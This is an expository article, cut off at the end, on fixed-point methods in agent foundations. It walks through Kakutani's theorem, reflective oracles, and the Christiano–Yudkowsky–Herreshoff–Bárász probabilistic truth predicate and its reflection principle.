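# Fixed-point methods in agent foundations: probabilistic truth predicates and reflective oracles

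## Why exact self-models fail, and what Kakutani's theorem offers

Agent foundations is mathematical research, developed around the study of AI safety, on what an idealised reasoner could believe and how it could decide. A recurring difficulty is that the reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, so a complete model of that world must include a model of the reasoner, and often of other reasoners that are modelling it in turn. Exact models of this sort lead to the same contradiction as the liar paradox. Fixed-point methods avoid the contradiction by letting some answers be probabilities.

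Most of the subject concerns two constructions. A probabilistic truth predicate assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about those probabilities. It came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduced the resulting paper, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, as a "loophole" in a classical theorem about truth. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs that may consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) used it to define agents that can reason about other agents of their own kind. The proofs that these two constructions exist both use a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941.

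### Two players who can read each other's code

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues use this game to challenge the assumption, common in decision theory and game theory, that agents are perfect Bayesian reasoners. Such a reasoner may be unsure which possible world is the actual one, but given any one world, it can deduce exactly what each of its available actions would bring about. Real agents lack the time and memory to do this, but even unlimited time and memory would not be enough.

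Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's full source code. Each program outputs either heads or tails, so there are four possible outcomes, and exactly one player loses in each. If the loser had predicted its opponent correctly, it would have chosen the other side of the coin and won. The players therefore cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions.

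A player can predict its opponent by running the opponent's code and looking at the result, but this works only if one of them tries it. If both do, the first program starts to run the second, which starts to run the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, grants that a universal Turing machine can predict any opponent whose code it has, but writes that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action". He concludes that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal. That may be too quick, because his argument rules out only a player who gets a definite and correct answer to every question about its opponent. Reflective oracles solve the game by giving random answers in the difficult cases, a possibility his argument doesn't exclude.

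Giving the players a halting oracle does not help either. A halting oracle is a hypothetical black box that correctly reports whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. A player with one can predict any ordinary program by using the oracle to check whether it stops and, if it does, running it to the end. But the opponent now has a halting oracle too, so it is no longer an ordinary program. No machine with a halting oracle can predict every other machine with one, because someone could build a machine that applies the predictor to its own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The second player in Matching Pennies, who wants a mismatch, is already close to being this machine. A stronger oracle, able to settle questions about machines with halting oracles, leads to the same problem because the players can have the stronger oracle as well.

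This kind of argument is called diagonalization. One assumes a complete list or a universal predictor, then uses it to construct an item that differs from whatever the list or predictor assigns to it.

Classical game theory avoids this problem by allowing mixed strategies, that is, probability distributions over actions. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues see a drawback, which is that this approach treats players as special objects that whoever describes the game must list explicitly. In the real world, a player is an ordinary physical object like a rock or a cloud, and a reasoner should be able to come across one without having it pointed out.

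### How a program or a sentence can refer to itself

The contrarian machine applied a predictor to its own code, and the players in the game had each other's code. A program can produce its own code by storing a recipe and applying it to itself. It can't simply store a copy of its full text, because it would then have to be longer than itself. An English version of the recipe is the instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it prints exactly the instruction.

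Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem is the general form. For any program *Q* that takes two inputs, there is a program *e* such that running *e* on an input *y* gives the same result as running *Q* on the pair (*e*, *y*). In other words, whatever one can do with a program's code, some program does with its own. The construction is short:

1. For any two-input program *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the one-input program that takes *y* and runs *x* on the pair (*x*, *y*). Producing the code of *s*(*x*) from the code of *x* is a mechanical matter.
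2. Let *p* be the program that, given a pair (*x*, *y*), works out *s*(*x*) and then runs *Q* on (*s*(*x*), *y*).
3. Let *e* be *s*(*p*). Running *e* on *y* means running *p* on (*p*, *y*), which means running *Q* on (*s*(*p*), *y*), and *s*(*p*) is *e*.

The method that gives a program access to its own code also works for two programs that need each other's code. One program with its own code can take an extra input, 1 or 2, that determines whether it acts as the first or second player. Each player can then write out the other's code by changing that digit.

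Logic has a counterpart, the diagonal lemma. Kurt Gödel showed how to number the formulas of a formal system, so that every sentence *G* has a code number, written ⌜*G*⌝, and statements about numbers can do duty as statements about sentences. The lemma concerns any system *F* with a modest amount of arithmetic and any formula *A*(*x*) with one free variable. There is then a sentence *D* for which *F* proves

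*D* ↔ *A*(⌜*D*⌝).

So *D* is provably equivalent to the claim that *D* has the property *A*, whatever *A* is. The construction follows the same steps as Kleene's, and *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen 2025) carries it out formally. The diagonalization of a formula is the sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variable with the formula's own number. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula "the diagonalization of formula number *x* has property *A*", and let *k* be the number of *B*(*x*). Then *D* is the sentence *B*(*k*), which means that the diagonalization of formula number *k* has property *A*. That diagonalization is *B*(*k*), which is *D*.

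*Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* points out that *D* refers to itself by description, not by name. Banning self-referential words would therefore not avoid the paradoxes, because *D* contains none. It is an ordinary statement about numbers and substitution, and any language that can do arithmetic contains it.

### The liar, Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem

The liar sentence *L* is "The sentence *L* is not true." If *L* is true, its claim holds, so *L* is not true. If *L* is not true, its claim again holds, so *L* is true. Either assumption leads to a contradiction. The contradiction comes from combining self-reference with a reversal, as it did for the predictor. Self-reference without a reversal can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example of the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", which can be called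 either true or false without contradiction.

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski used the liar paradox to prove that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can contain its own truth predicate. Such a predicate would be, at minimum, a formula True(*x*) in the system's own language for which the system proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. If the system had one, applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(*x*)" would yield a sentence *G* for which the system proves *G* ↔ not True(⌜*G*⌝). But the system also proves True(⌜*G*⌝) ↔ *G*, so it would prove *G* ↔ not *G* and be inconsistent.

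In the draft excerpt that MIRI published, Christiano and his co-authors review the usual responses. The most popular is a tower of languages, each containing a truth predicate for the one below it but none for itself. This is consistent, but like the ladder of ever stronger oracles, it has no place for two reasoners of equal standing who think about each other. Another response is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. They object that such a language has no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that there is no bound on how many sentences are undefined. When self-reference is the object of study, many sensible properties become undefined along with the liar sentence. They propose instead to give the troublesome sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

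Löb's theorem is a related limit on proof rather than truth. If a system with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ", then it can already prove φ. Statements of that conditional form express only trust in the system's own proofs, yet a consistent system can prove them only when it can prove φ anyway. When φ is a contradiction, the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning resembles Curry's paradox, which starts from a sentence *C* reading "If this sentence is true, then *F*". If *C* is true, then *F* follows, so the conditional holds. That conditional is *C* itself, so *F* is true as well, whatever *F* is. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns this argument into a proof of Löb's theorem. The theorem also explains why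 an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

### Kakutani's theorem and the liar on an interval

The liar sentence has no consistent truth value, because 0 and 1 each imply the other. Probabilities also allow values in between. A stable value is a fixed point, and Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which one exists.

Kakutani's theorem is about correspondences. A correspondence *f* on a set *S* sends each point *x* of *S* to a set *f*(*x*) of points of *S*, which we can think of as the permitted responses to *x*. A fixed point is a point *x* that lies in *f*(*x*), so it is a permitted response to itself. The theorem is as follows.

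> Let *S* be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of *n*-dimensional space, and let *f* be a correspondence from *S* to itself. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is nonempty and convex for every *x* in *S*, and that *f* has a closed graph. Then *f* has a fixed point.

In finite dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded, so *S* contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity. The map that adds 1 to every real number has no fixed point, because the line is unbounded. Halving has no fixed point on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out, because the only candidate is 0. "Convex" means that *S* contains the line segment between any two of its points. A circle is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. The conditions on *f* need more explanation, and the liar sentence illustrates them best.

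Let *x* be the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence "The probability of this sentence is less than 1/2". If *x* is below 1/2, the sentence is true, and the appropriate response is 1. If *x* is above 1/2, the sentence is false and the response is 0. At exactly 1/2, let every number from 0 to 1 be permitted:

- *f*(*x*) = {1} for *x* < 1/2
- *f*(*x*) = [0, 1] for *x* = 1/2
- *f*(*x*) = {0} for *x* > 1/2

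The interval [0, 1] is nonempty, compact and convex, and so is each image. The point 1/2 lies in its own image, so it is a fixed point. It is the only one, because the response is 1 below 1/2 and 0 above it.

The image at 1/2 has to contain more than a literal reading of the sentence allows. A probability of exactly 1/2 is not less than 1/2, so read literally, the sentence is false and the only output should be 0. That version has no fixed point. It violates the closed graph condition, which requires that if a sequence of inputs converges, and a choice of permitted outputs converges along with it, then the limit output is permitted at the limit input. Inputs approaching 1/2 from below all have the output 1, and inputs approaching from above all have the output 0, so both outputs must be permitted at 1/2.

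Suppose the image at 1/2 is only {0, 1}. The graph is now closed, but there is still no fixed point, because 1/2 is not in {0, 1}. The image is not convex, and making it convex means adding everything between 0 and 1. Together, the two conditions therefore require the full interval [0, 1], the same image that seemed too generous. The reasoner gives up a definite verdict on which side of the threshold it is on when it is exactly at the threshold. The reflection principle of the 2013 work allows the same slack throughout a whole language, which can describe its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

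A proof for the interval [0, 1] shows where each condition is used. Some output at 0 is at or to the right of 0, and some output at 1 is at or to the left of 1, because all outputs are in [0, 1]. We cut the interval in half. The midpoint has at least one output, which is either at or to the right of the midpoint or to the left of it, so one of the two halves again has a left end with an output at or to its right and a right end with an output at or to its left. We keep that half and repeat, and the intervals shrink to a single point *x*. By compactness, there is a subsequence of these intervals for which the outputs at the left ends converge to some *p* ≥ *x* and those at the right ends converge to some *q* ≤ *x*. Because the graph is closed, *p* and *q* are permitted outputs at *x*. The set of permitted outputs at *x* is convex and *x* lies between *p* and *q*, so *x* is also a permitted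 output at *x*. For the liar, *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and *x* is 1/2.

The theorem guarantees a fixed point, but not a unique one. If the sentence is changed to "The probability of this sentence is more than 1/2", a probabilistic truth-teller, the response is 0 for assigned probabilities below 1/2, 1 for those above it, and any value from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2. Then 0, 1/2 and 1 are all fixed points, and the theorem gives no reason to choose among them.

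Luitzen Brouwer's older theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous, single-valued function from a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself. It does not apply to the liar, whose response jumps from 1 to 0, because no single value at the threshold makes the response continuous. If the liar's threshold is 0.3 and the response instead falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a band of width 0.1 centred on the threshold, Brouwer's theorem applies and the fixed point is about 0.318. With a band of width 0.01, the fixed point is about 0.302. As the width goes to zero, the line approaches the vertical segment that the correspondence has at 0.3, and the fixed points converge to 0.3. One can derive Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's in much this way, by approximating the correspondence with continuous functions and using the closed graph to show that a limit of their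 fixed points is a fixed point of the correspondence.

### Nash's precedent, and infinitely many probabilities

Nash (1949), *Equilibrium points in n person games*, applied this theorem to agents who respond to one another more than sixty years before agent foundations began. The paper treats a choice of one mixed strategy for every player as a single point. One point counters another if each player's strategy in the first maximizes that player's expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. The correspondence sends each point to the set of points that counter it. This set is convex because a mixture of best responses is also a best response, and the correspondence has a closed graph because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. Kakutani's theorem then gives a point that counters itself, now called a Nash equilibrium. Nash credits David Gale with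 suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem. Like a player in Matching Pennies who faces a fair coin, a player at the liar's threshold finds both choices equally good, so every mixture of them is permitted.

Nash needed only finitely many numbers, one for each action of each player, but assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language takes infinitely many, one for each sentence. Ky Fan and Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Kakutani's theorem from *n*-dimensional space to any locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space, with the other conditions unchanged. "Hausdorff" means that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and "locally convex" means that every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods.

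Glicksberg proves the result by approximation. He takes a small closed convex neighbourhood *V* of zero as a margin of error. Since *S* is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of *S* lies within *V* of at least one of them. The convex hull of these points is finite-dimensional, and on it he allows any response within *V* of one permitted by the original correspondence. The ordinary Kakutani theorem gives this enlarged correspondence a fixed point. As *V* shrinks, compactness ensures that these approximate fixed points accumulate around some point, and the closed graph makes that point an exact fixed point of the original correspondence. Glicksberg then uses the result to prove that games with infinitely many pure strategies have equilibria, provided that the strategy spaces are compact and the payoffs continuous.

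It remains to show that the set of probability assignments is convex and compact. A formal language usually has countably many sentences, so an assignment can be written as an infinite sequence of numbers in [0, 1]. The set of all such sequences is convex because averaging two of them coordinate by coordinate keeps every entry between 0 and 1. For compactness, we use the product topology, in which a sequence of assignments converges when the probability of each sentence converges, possibly at different rates. Given any sequence of assignments, we can choose a subsequence along which the first sentence's probability converges, then a further subsequence along which the second sentence's probability also converges, and so on. Taking the nth term of the nth subsequence for each n gives a subsequence along which every sentence's probability converges. This is the countable case of Tychonoff's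 theorem, which states that a product of compact spaces is compact.

The result would fail under a stricter notion of convergence. Consider the assignments that give probability 1 to the *n*th sentence in the list and 0 to all others. If distance is the largest disagreement on any sentence, any two of these assignments are at distance 1, so no subsequence converges. In the product topology they converge to the assignment that is 0 everywhere, since each sentence has probability 0 from some point on. Each basic neighbourhood in this topology restricts the probabilities of only finitely many sentences to intervals, so it is convex, and the space meets Glicksberg's conditions.

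Most of these sequences are useless as beliefs. The one just mentioned gives probability 0 to tautologies. The assignments of interest are the coherent distributions, which obey the laws of probability and respect logical equivalence. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an exposition of the 2013 paper, lists conditions such as *P*(φ) = *P*(φ and ψ) + *P*(φ and not ψ), together with probability 1 for tautologies and 0 for contradictions. Each condition is a linear equation in finitely many coordinates, so averages and limits of coherent distributions are also coherent. The set of coherent distributions is therefore convex and closed, and it is compact because it is a closed subset of a compact space. The same holds if we also require probability 1 for every axiom of some consistent theory. This smaller set is nonempty because any model of the theory gives a distribution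 in it, with probability 1 for every sentence true in the model and 0 for every other sentence. It remains to find a correspondence on this set whose fixed points are the distributions that describe themselves correctly.

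## A probability predicate for a language that describes its own probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found such a correspondence in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft paper of March 2013. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounts that Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where the four of them spent a week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed to work. The difficulty was deciding how accurately a distribution should describe itself. Some distributions can describe themselves to any finite precision, though never exactly.

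### The language and its new symbol

The construction starts with a consistent theory *T* in a language *L* that can encode its own sentences as numbers and name every rational number. *T* can be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is enough. The extended language *L*′ adds a symbol, Pr, that applies to the code numbers of sentences. Pr(⌜φ⌝) is meant to be the probability of φ, where φ can be any sentence of *L*′, including one that contains Pr. Arithmetic has no real numbers for Pr to take as values, so *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* replaces the function with a relation between a code number and two rationals, meaning that the probability lies between them.

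Pr is a symbol in the language *L*′, while *P* is a function outside the language that assigns a number to each sentence of *L*′. So far nothing connects the two. A coherent *P* can assign probability 1 to both φ and the sentence Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 1/2. The reflection principle rules out mismatches of this kind.

Many logics of probability avoid self-reference by treating "the probability is at least 0.7" as an operator that attaches to a sentence, like "not". Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that such a language cannot easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because this generalises over everything Billy might believe. A predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences can express it, but the diagonal lemma then also provides sentences about their own probabilities. Some of these describe ordinary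 situations. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that he will is below 1/2.

### Coherent distributions as lotteries over models

A model of a language is a structure in which every sentence is either true or false. A distribution *P* is coherent if there is a probability measure on models such that *P*(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a model drawn at random. A coherent *P* therefore obeys the laws of probability listed earlier and gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability.

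Conversely, any assignment of numbers in [0, 1] with these properties comes from a probability distribution over models. The draft omitted the condition on equivalent sentences. Readers of the *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* noticed that without it they could not even prove that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ".

The proof of the converse builds a theory at random. We go through a list of all the sentences and skip any that our earlier choices already settle. We add each remaining sentence with its probability conditional on the choices so far, and otherwise add its negation. The result is a consistent theory that, for every sentence, implies either the sentence or its negation. The conditional probability of a given φ can change at each step, but its expected value after the step equals its value before. It starts at *P*(φ) and ends at 1 if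 the theory implies φ and at 0 if not, so the theory implies φ with probability *P*(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so a random theory also gives a random model.

Coherence rules out giving probability 1/2 to every sentence that *T* neither proves nor refutes. One reader of Yudkowsky's announcement suggested doing this, with probability 1 for whatever *T* proves and 0 for whatever it refutes. Another replied with three statements about set theory: the axiom of choice is false; the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false; and both are true. ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) neither proves nor refutes any of the three, so each would get probability 1/2. Exactly one of them must hold, so their probabilities have to add up to 1.

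### The outer reflection principle

Suppose we ask for a distribution that describes itself as follows: whenever *a* ≤ *P*(φ) ≤ *b*, *P* gives probability 1 to the sentence *a* ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ *b*. With *a* = *b*, this is exact knowledge of one's own probabilities. No coherent distribution meets this demand. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence *G* for which *T* proves

*G* ↔ Pr(⌜*G*⌝) < 0.3.

If *P*(*G*) is below 0.3, it is at most some rational *b* below 0.3. Then *P* gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜*G*⌝) ≤ *b*, and therefore to *G*. If *P*(*G*) is 0.3 or more, *P* gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜*G*⌝) ≥ 0.3, and therefore probability 0 to *G*. Both cases are contradictory.

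The outer reflection principle differs only in that its intervals are open. For every sentence φ of *L*′ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

> If *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b*) = 1.

The contradiction disappears because an open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers on both sides of it. If *P*(*G*) is exactly 0.3, no instance of the principle determines whether Pr(⌜*G*⌝) is below 0.3. The endpoints *a* and *b* may lie outside [0, 1], so the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1. If *P*(φ) = 1, for example, *P* gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is between 0.999 and 1.001.

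The principle, which we state from outside *L*′, requires *P* to give probability 1 to each of infinitely many separate sentences. It does not require *P* to give probability 1 to the principle itself, stated as a single general sentence of *L*′. That further requirement, called the inner reflection principle, leads back to a contradiction.

There is also a version that runs from what *P* gives probability to, back to what is true of *P*:

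> If *P*(*a* ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ *b*) > 0, then *a* ≤ *P*(φ) ≤ *b*.

To derive it, suppose *P*(φ) is less than *a*, and choose a rational *c* below *P*(φ). Then *c* < *P*(φ) < *a*, so by the outer principle *P* gives probability 1 to *c* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *a*. This sentence is incompatible with *a* ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ *b*, which therefore has probability 0. The argument is the same if *P*(φ) is greater than *b*. The inequalities are weak here because the negation of "less than *a*" is "at least *a*".

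Because the condition is "greater than 0", assigning any positive probability to such a claim guarantees that the claim is true. A distribution that obeys the principle can therefore have almost no uncertainty about its own values. For any rational threshold other than *P*(φ), the sentence that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is below the threshold has probability 1 if *P*(φ) is below it and 0 if *P*(φ) is above it. The sentence can have an intermediate probability only when the threshold is exactly *P*(φ).

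### Why such a distribution exists

Let *A* be the set of coherent distributions on *L*′ that assign probability 1 to every axiom of *T*. This set is nonempty, convex and compact, so Fan and Glicksberg's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to a suitable correspondence on it.

For each *P* in *A*, let *R*(*P*) be the set of all sentences *a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b* for which *P*(φ) lies between *a* and *b*. Together these sentences describe *P* to any finite precision. The correspondence *f* sends *P* to the set of distributions in *A* that give probability 1 to every sentence in *R*(*P*). A fixed point is therefore a distribution that gives probability 1 to these correct descriptions of itself, which is exactly the outer reflection principle. Three conditions remain to be checked.

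**The set *f*(*P*) is nonempty.** We need a model of *T* in which every sentence in *R*(*P*) is true. By the compactness theorem of logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset does, so it is enough to find a model of *T* that satisfies any given finite set of sentences from *R*(*P*). Such a set restricts finitely many values of Pr to open intervals, and the intervals for any one sentence φ overlap because they all contain *P*(φ). We can therefore take a model of *T* and let Pr have a suitable rational value for each such φ and 0 for everything else, since *T* does not mention Pr. Compactness then gives a model for all of *R*(*P*), and the distribution that assigns probability 1 to every sentence true in that model and 0 to every other sentence belongs to *f*(*P*). This distribution need not resemble *P*. For example, if *P*(*G*) is 0.5, every member of *f*(*P*) gives *G*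 probability 0, because Pr(⌜*G*⌝) must then be close to 0.5 and cannot be below 0.3.

**The set *f*(*P*) is convex.** If two distributions both give a sentence probability 1, so does any weighted average of them.

**The graph of *f* is closed.** Suppose *P*₁, *P*₂, … converge to *P*, and *Q*₁, *Q*₂, … converge to *Q*, with each *Q*ₙ in *f*(*P*ₙ). We must show that *Q* is in *f*(*P*). Let *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*. Since *P*ₙ(φ) converges to *P*(φ), we have *a* < *P*ₙ(φ) < *b* for all large enough *n*. For those *n*, *Q*ₙ gives probability 1 to *a* < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < *b*, so the limit *Q* does too. This step needs open intervals, because *P*ₙ(φ) could converge to an endpoint of a closed interval without ever entering the interval.

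Kakutani's theorem now gives a *P* that lies in *f*(*P*). The proof does not provide a way to compute it.

The nonemptiness argument relies on *T* having no axioms about Pr. ZFC, for example, has an axiom for each formula that can pick out a subset of a given set, and the theorem does not allow those formulas to contain Pr. In the discussion of the draft, Benja Fallenstein pointed out that the proof still works for a theory that mentions Pr, provided that the theory is consistent with *R*(*P*) for every coherent *P*. ZFC with Pr allowed in these axioms meets the condition, since an ordinary function inside set theory can serve as Pr. Christiano agreed that this would work.

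### A sentence with probability exactly 0.3

The principle determines the probability of *G*. Since *T* proves that *G* is equivalent to Pr(⌜*G*⌝) < 0.3, the two sentences have the same probability. If *P*(*G*) were below 0.3, the sentence Pr(⌜*G*⌝) < 0.3 would have probability 1, so *P*(*G*) would be 1. If *P*(*G*) were above 0.3, the sentence Pr(⌜*G*⌝) > 0.3 would have probability 1, so *P*(*G*) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *P*(*G*) must be 0.3.

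The correspondence *f* handles *G* the same way the simple correspondence on [0, 1] handled the probabilistic liar, except that the threshold is 0.3 instead of 1/2.

It follows that the sentence Pr(⌜*G*⌝) < 0.3 also has probability 0.3. *P* gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜*G*⌝) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and the same holds for any narrower open interval around 0.3 with rational endpoints. So for every such interval, *P* gives probability 0.3 to Pr(⌜*G*⌝) lying in the part below 0.3, and 0.7 to its lying in the rest. Yudkowsky describes this as a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over. That is slightly too specific, because the principle does not determine how much of the 0.7 goes to exactly 0.3.

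In the lottery over models, 30% of the draws give a model in which Pr(⌜*G*⌝) is less than 0.3 but greater than 0.3 − 1/*n* for every ordinary positive whole number *n*. No ordinary real number satisfies this, so these models contain infinitesimals.

### The truth-teller has three possible probabilities

Let *H* be a sentence for which *T* proves *H* ↔ Pr(⌜*H*⌝) > 0.5. If *P*(*H*) is above 0.5, the right-hand side has probability 1, so *P*(*H*) is 1. If *P*(*H*) is below 0.5, the right-hand side has probability 0, so *P*(*H*) is 0. The possible values of *P*(*H*) are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (Maurmann, 2014) reached the same three candidates but found no obvious way to narrow them down.

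All three values occur, as we can see by repeating the existence proof with the probability of *H* held fixed. For each value *v*, we keep only the distributions in *A* that give *H* probability *v*. This smaller set is still convex and compact, and the only new thing to check is whether each *P* in it has a response that is also in it.

- For *v* = 1, the sentences in *R*(*P*) place Pr(⌜*H*⌝) near 1. *H* is true in every model of them, so every response gives *H* probability 1.
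- For *v* = 0, they place Pr(⌜*H*⌝) near 0, so every response gives *H* probability 0.
- For *v* = 0.5, they place Pr(⌜*H*⌝) near 0.5 without determining the side. Some models of *T* and *R*(*P*) have it above 0.5 and others do not. An equal mixture of one model of each kind gives *H* probability 0.5.

So for each value, there is a distribution that satisfies the outer reflection principle. The principle rules out some probabilities for sentences like *H*, but it doesn't single out one distribution.

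Maurmann had hoped that a probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem would settle the matter. Löb's theorem implies that, in ordinary logic, a sentence provably equivalent to its own provability is provable. The proof uses a sentence like Curry's, and Maurmann tried the same approach with a sentence *C* equivalent to "if Pr(⌜*C*⌝) > 0, then Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1", where θ is any sentence. Suppose *P*(*C*) > 0. By outer reflection, Pr(⌜*C*⌝) > 0 then has probability 1. Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1 is therefore true in almost every model where *C* is true, so it has positive probability. By the contrapositive of outer reflection, *P*(θ) = 1. This proves that if *P*(*C*) > 0, then *P*(θ) = 1, which is what *C* states about *P*.

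The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude *C* itself, and θ would follow. That step fails here because the conditional amounts to "either *P*(*C*) is exactly 0 or *P*(θ) is exactly 1", and outer reflection guarantees probability 1 for true statements about *P* only when they are strict inequalities. If *P*(θ) is less than 1, then *P*(*C*) = 0, even though *C*, read as a statement about *P*, is true. If the step worked, every sentence would have probability 1. No other argument from coherence and outer reflection could fix the probability of the truth-teller either, because all three values are compatible with both.

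### Is the theorem trivial, or only half of what is needed?

The first version of the draft contained a misprint that made its main theorem nearly trivial. A reader posting as tickli noticed that the reflection principle in the theorem covered only sentences φ of the base language *L*. This restricted principle is easy to satisfy using only the probabilities 0 and 1. One can start with a model of *T*, let Pr be 1 for the sentences of *L* that are true in it and 0 for the rest, and give probability 1 to every sentence true in the resulting model of *L*′. This construction is the first step of Tarski's hierarchy, in which each language describes the truths of the language below it.

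Christiano replied that a prime mark was missing. The principle should have covered all of *L*′, and the proof already established this. The corrected statement rules out the easy solution. If a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.5" had probability 0, it would also have to have probability 1, and vice versa, so its probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Another complaint was that the principle runs in only one direction. Tarski's schema is a biconditional, and Abram Demski, another reader, noted that many theories of truth avoid paradox by keeping only half of it. Theories that keep the step from φ to True(⌜φ⌝) tend to count too many sentences as true. Christiano replied that the contrapositive gives the other direction, with weak inequalities in place of strict ones.

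The difference between strict and non-strict inequalities matters only at endpoints. Consider a sentence *K* equivalent to Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1. If *P*(*K*) were below 1, then Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1 would have probability 1, and so would *K*. Hence *P*(*K*) is exactly 1. But then *P* also gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜*K*⌝) < 1, which is a false statement about *P* itself, so a strict converse of the outer principle fails. The error is smaller than any positive rational number. Christiano was content with this limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers use. The comparison seems fair for most purposes, but it is less reassuring for arguments with infinitely many steps, where each step may use up some of the margin for error.

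### Does a metalanguage return?

tickli's other objection went deeper. Nobody had shown that a formula of *L* could define the distribution *P*. Pr is a new symbol, and what ties it to *P* is a theorem that we prove from outside, in ordinary set theory. This looks like the metalanguage that the construction was supposed to make unnecessary.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015), joint work with Sam Eisenstat, answers much of this objection. It replaces the extra symbol with a formula δ, written in the language of *T* itself. This formula defines a distribution that satisfies the outer reflection principle with δ in place of Pr.

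The original proof does not carry over directly, because its nonemptiness step depended on being free to interpret Pr in any way. *T* may well prove things about δ. If it proves that δ gives some sentence the value 0, and *P* gives that sentence 0.7, no distribution can both respect *T* and describe *P* correctly. The solution is to define δ so that *T* can prove almost nothing about its values. The definition refers to itself, as the diagonal lemma allows, and has two steps:

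1. Search for a proof in *T* that δ does *not* have some particular finite pattern of values, where a pattern assigns an interval to each of finitely many sentences. If the search finds such a proof, output values that fit exactly that pattern.
2. If there is no such proof, output a fixed point of the correspondence.

Suppose *T* ruled out some pattern. Then the search would find a proof, and *T* could verify which proof the search finds first. *T* would therefore prove that δ has a pattern it had ruled out, which is impossible if *T* is consistent. So *T* rules out no finite pattern. By compactness, the correspondence then has nonempty values, so Kakutani's theorem applies and the second step has a fixed point to output.

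Another version of the second step makes the distribution limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each probability, but with no computable bound on the current guess's error. The distribution cannot be fully computable. A program that could calculate the probabilities to any desired precision could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by refining its estimate for each sentence until it could exclude either 0 or 1. No program can do this for a theory with enough arithmetic.

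However, *T* can prove little about δ. In particular, it cannot prove that δ defines a distribution coherent over *T*. Such a distribution gives every theorem of *T* probability 1 and every contradiction 0, so its existence implies that *T* is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency. Christiano, commenting on the result, did not think this mattered much, because a reasoner can learn about the distribution by conditioning on observations, as long as the distribution does not give probability 1 to falsehoods about itself. The result therefore only partly answers the metalanguage objection, because the language can define its own probabilities but proving that the definition works takes a stronger theory.

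### In what sense this defines truth

MIRI said the result seemed to be "the first definition of truth which is expressive enough for use in reflective ...". We can test this claim by interpreting "φ is true" as Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2 and finding the probability that Tarski's biconditional then has.

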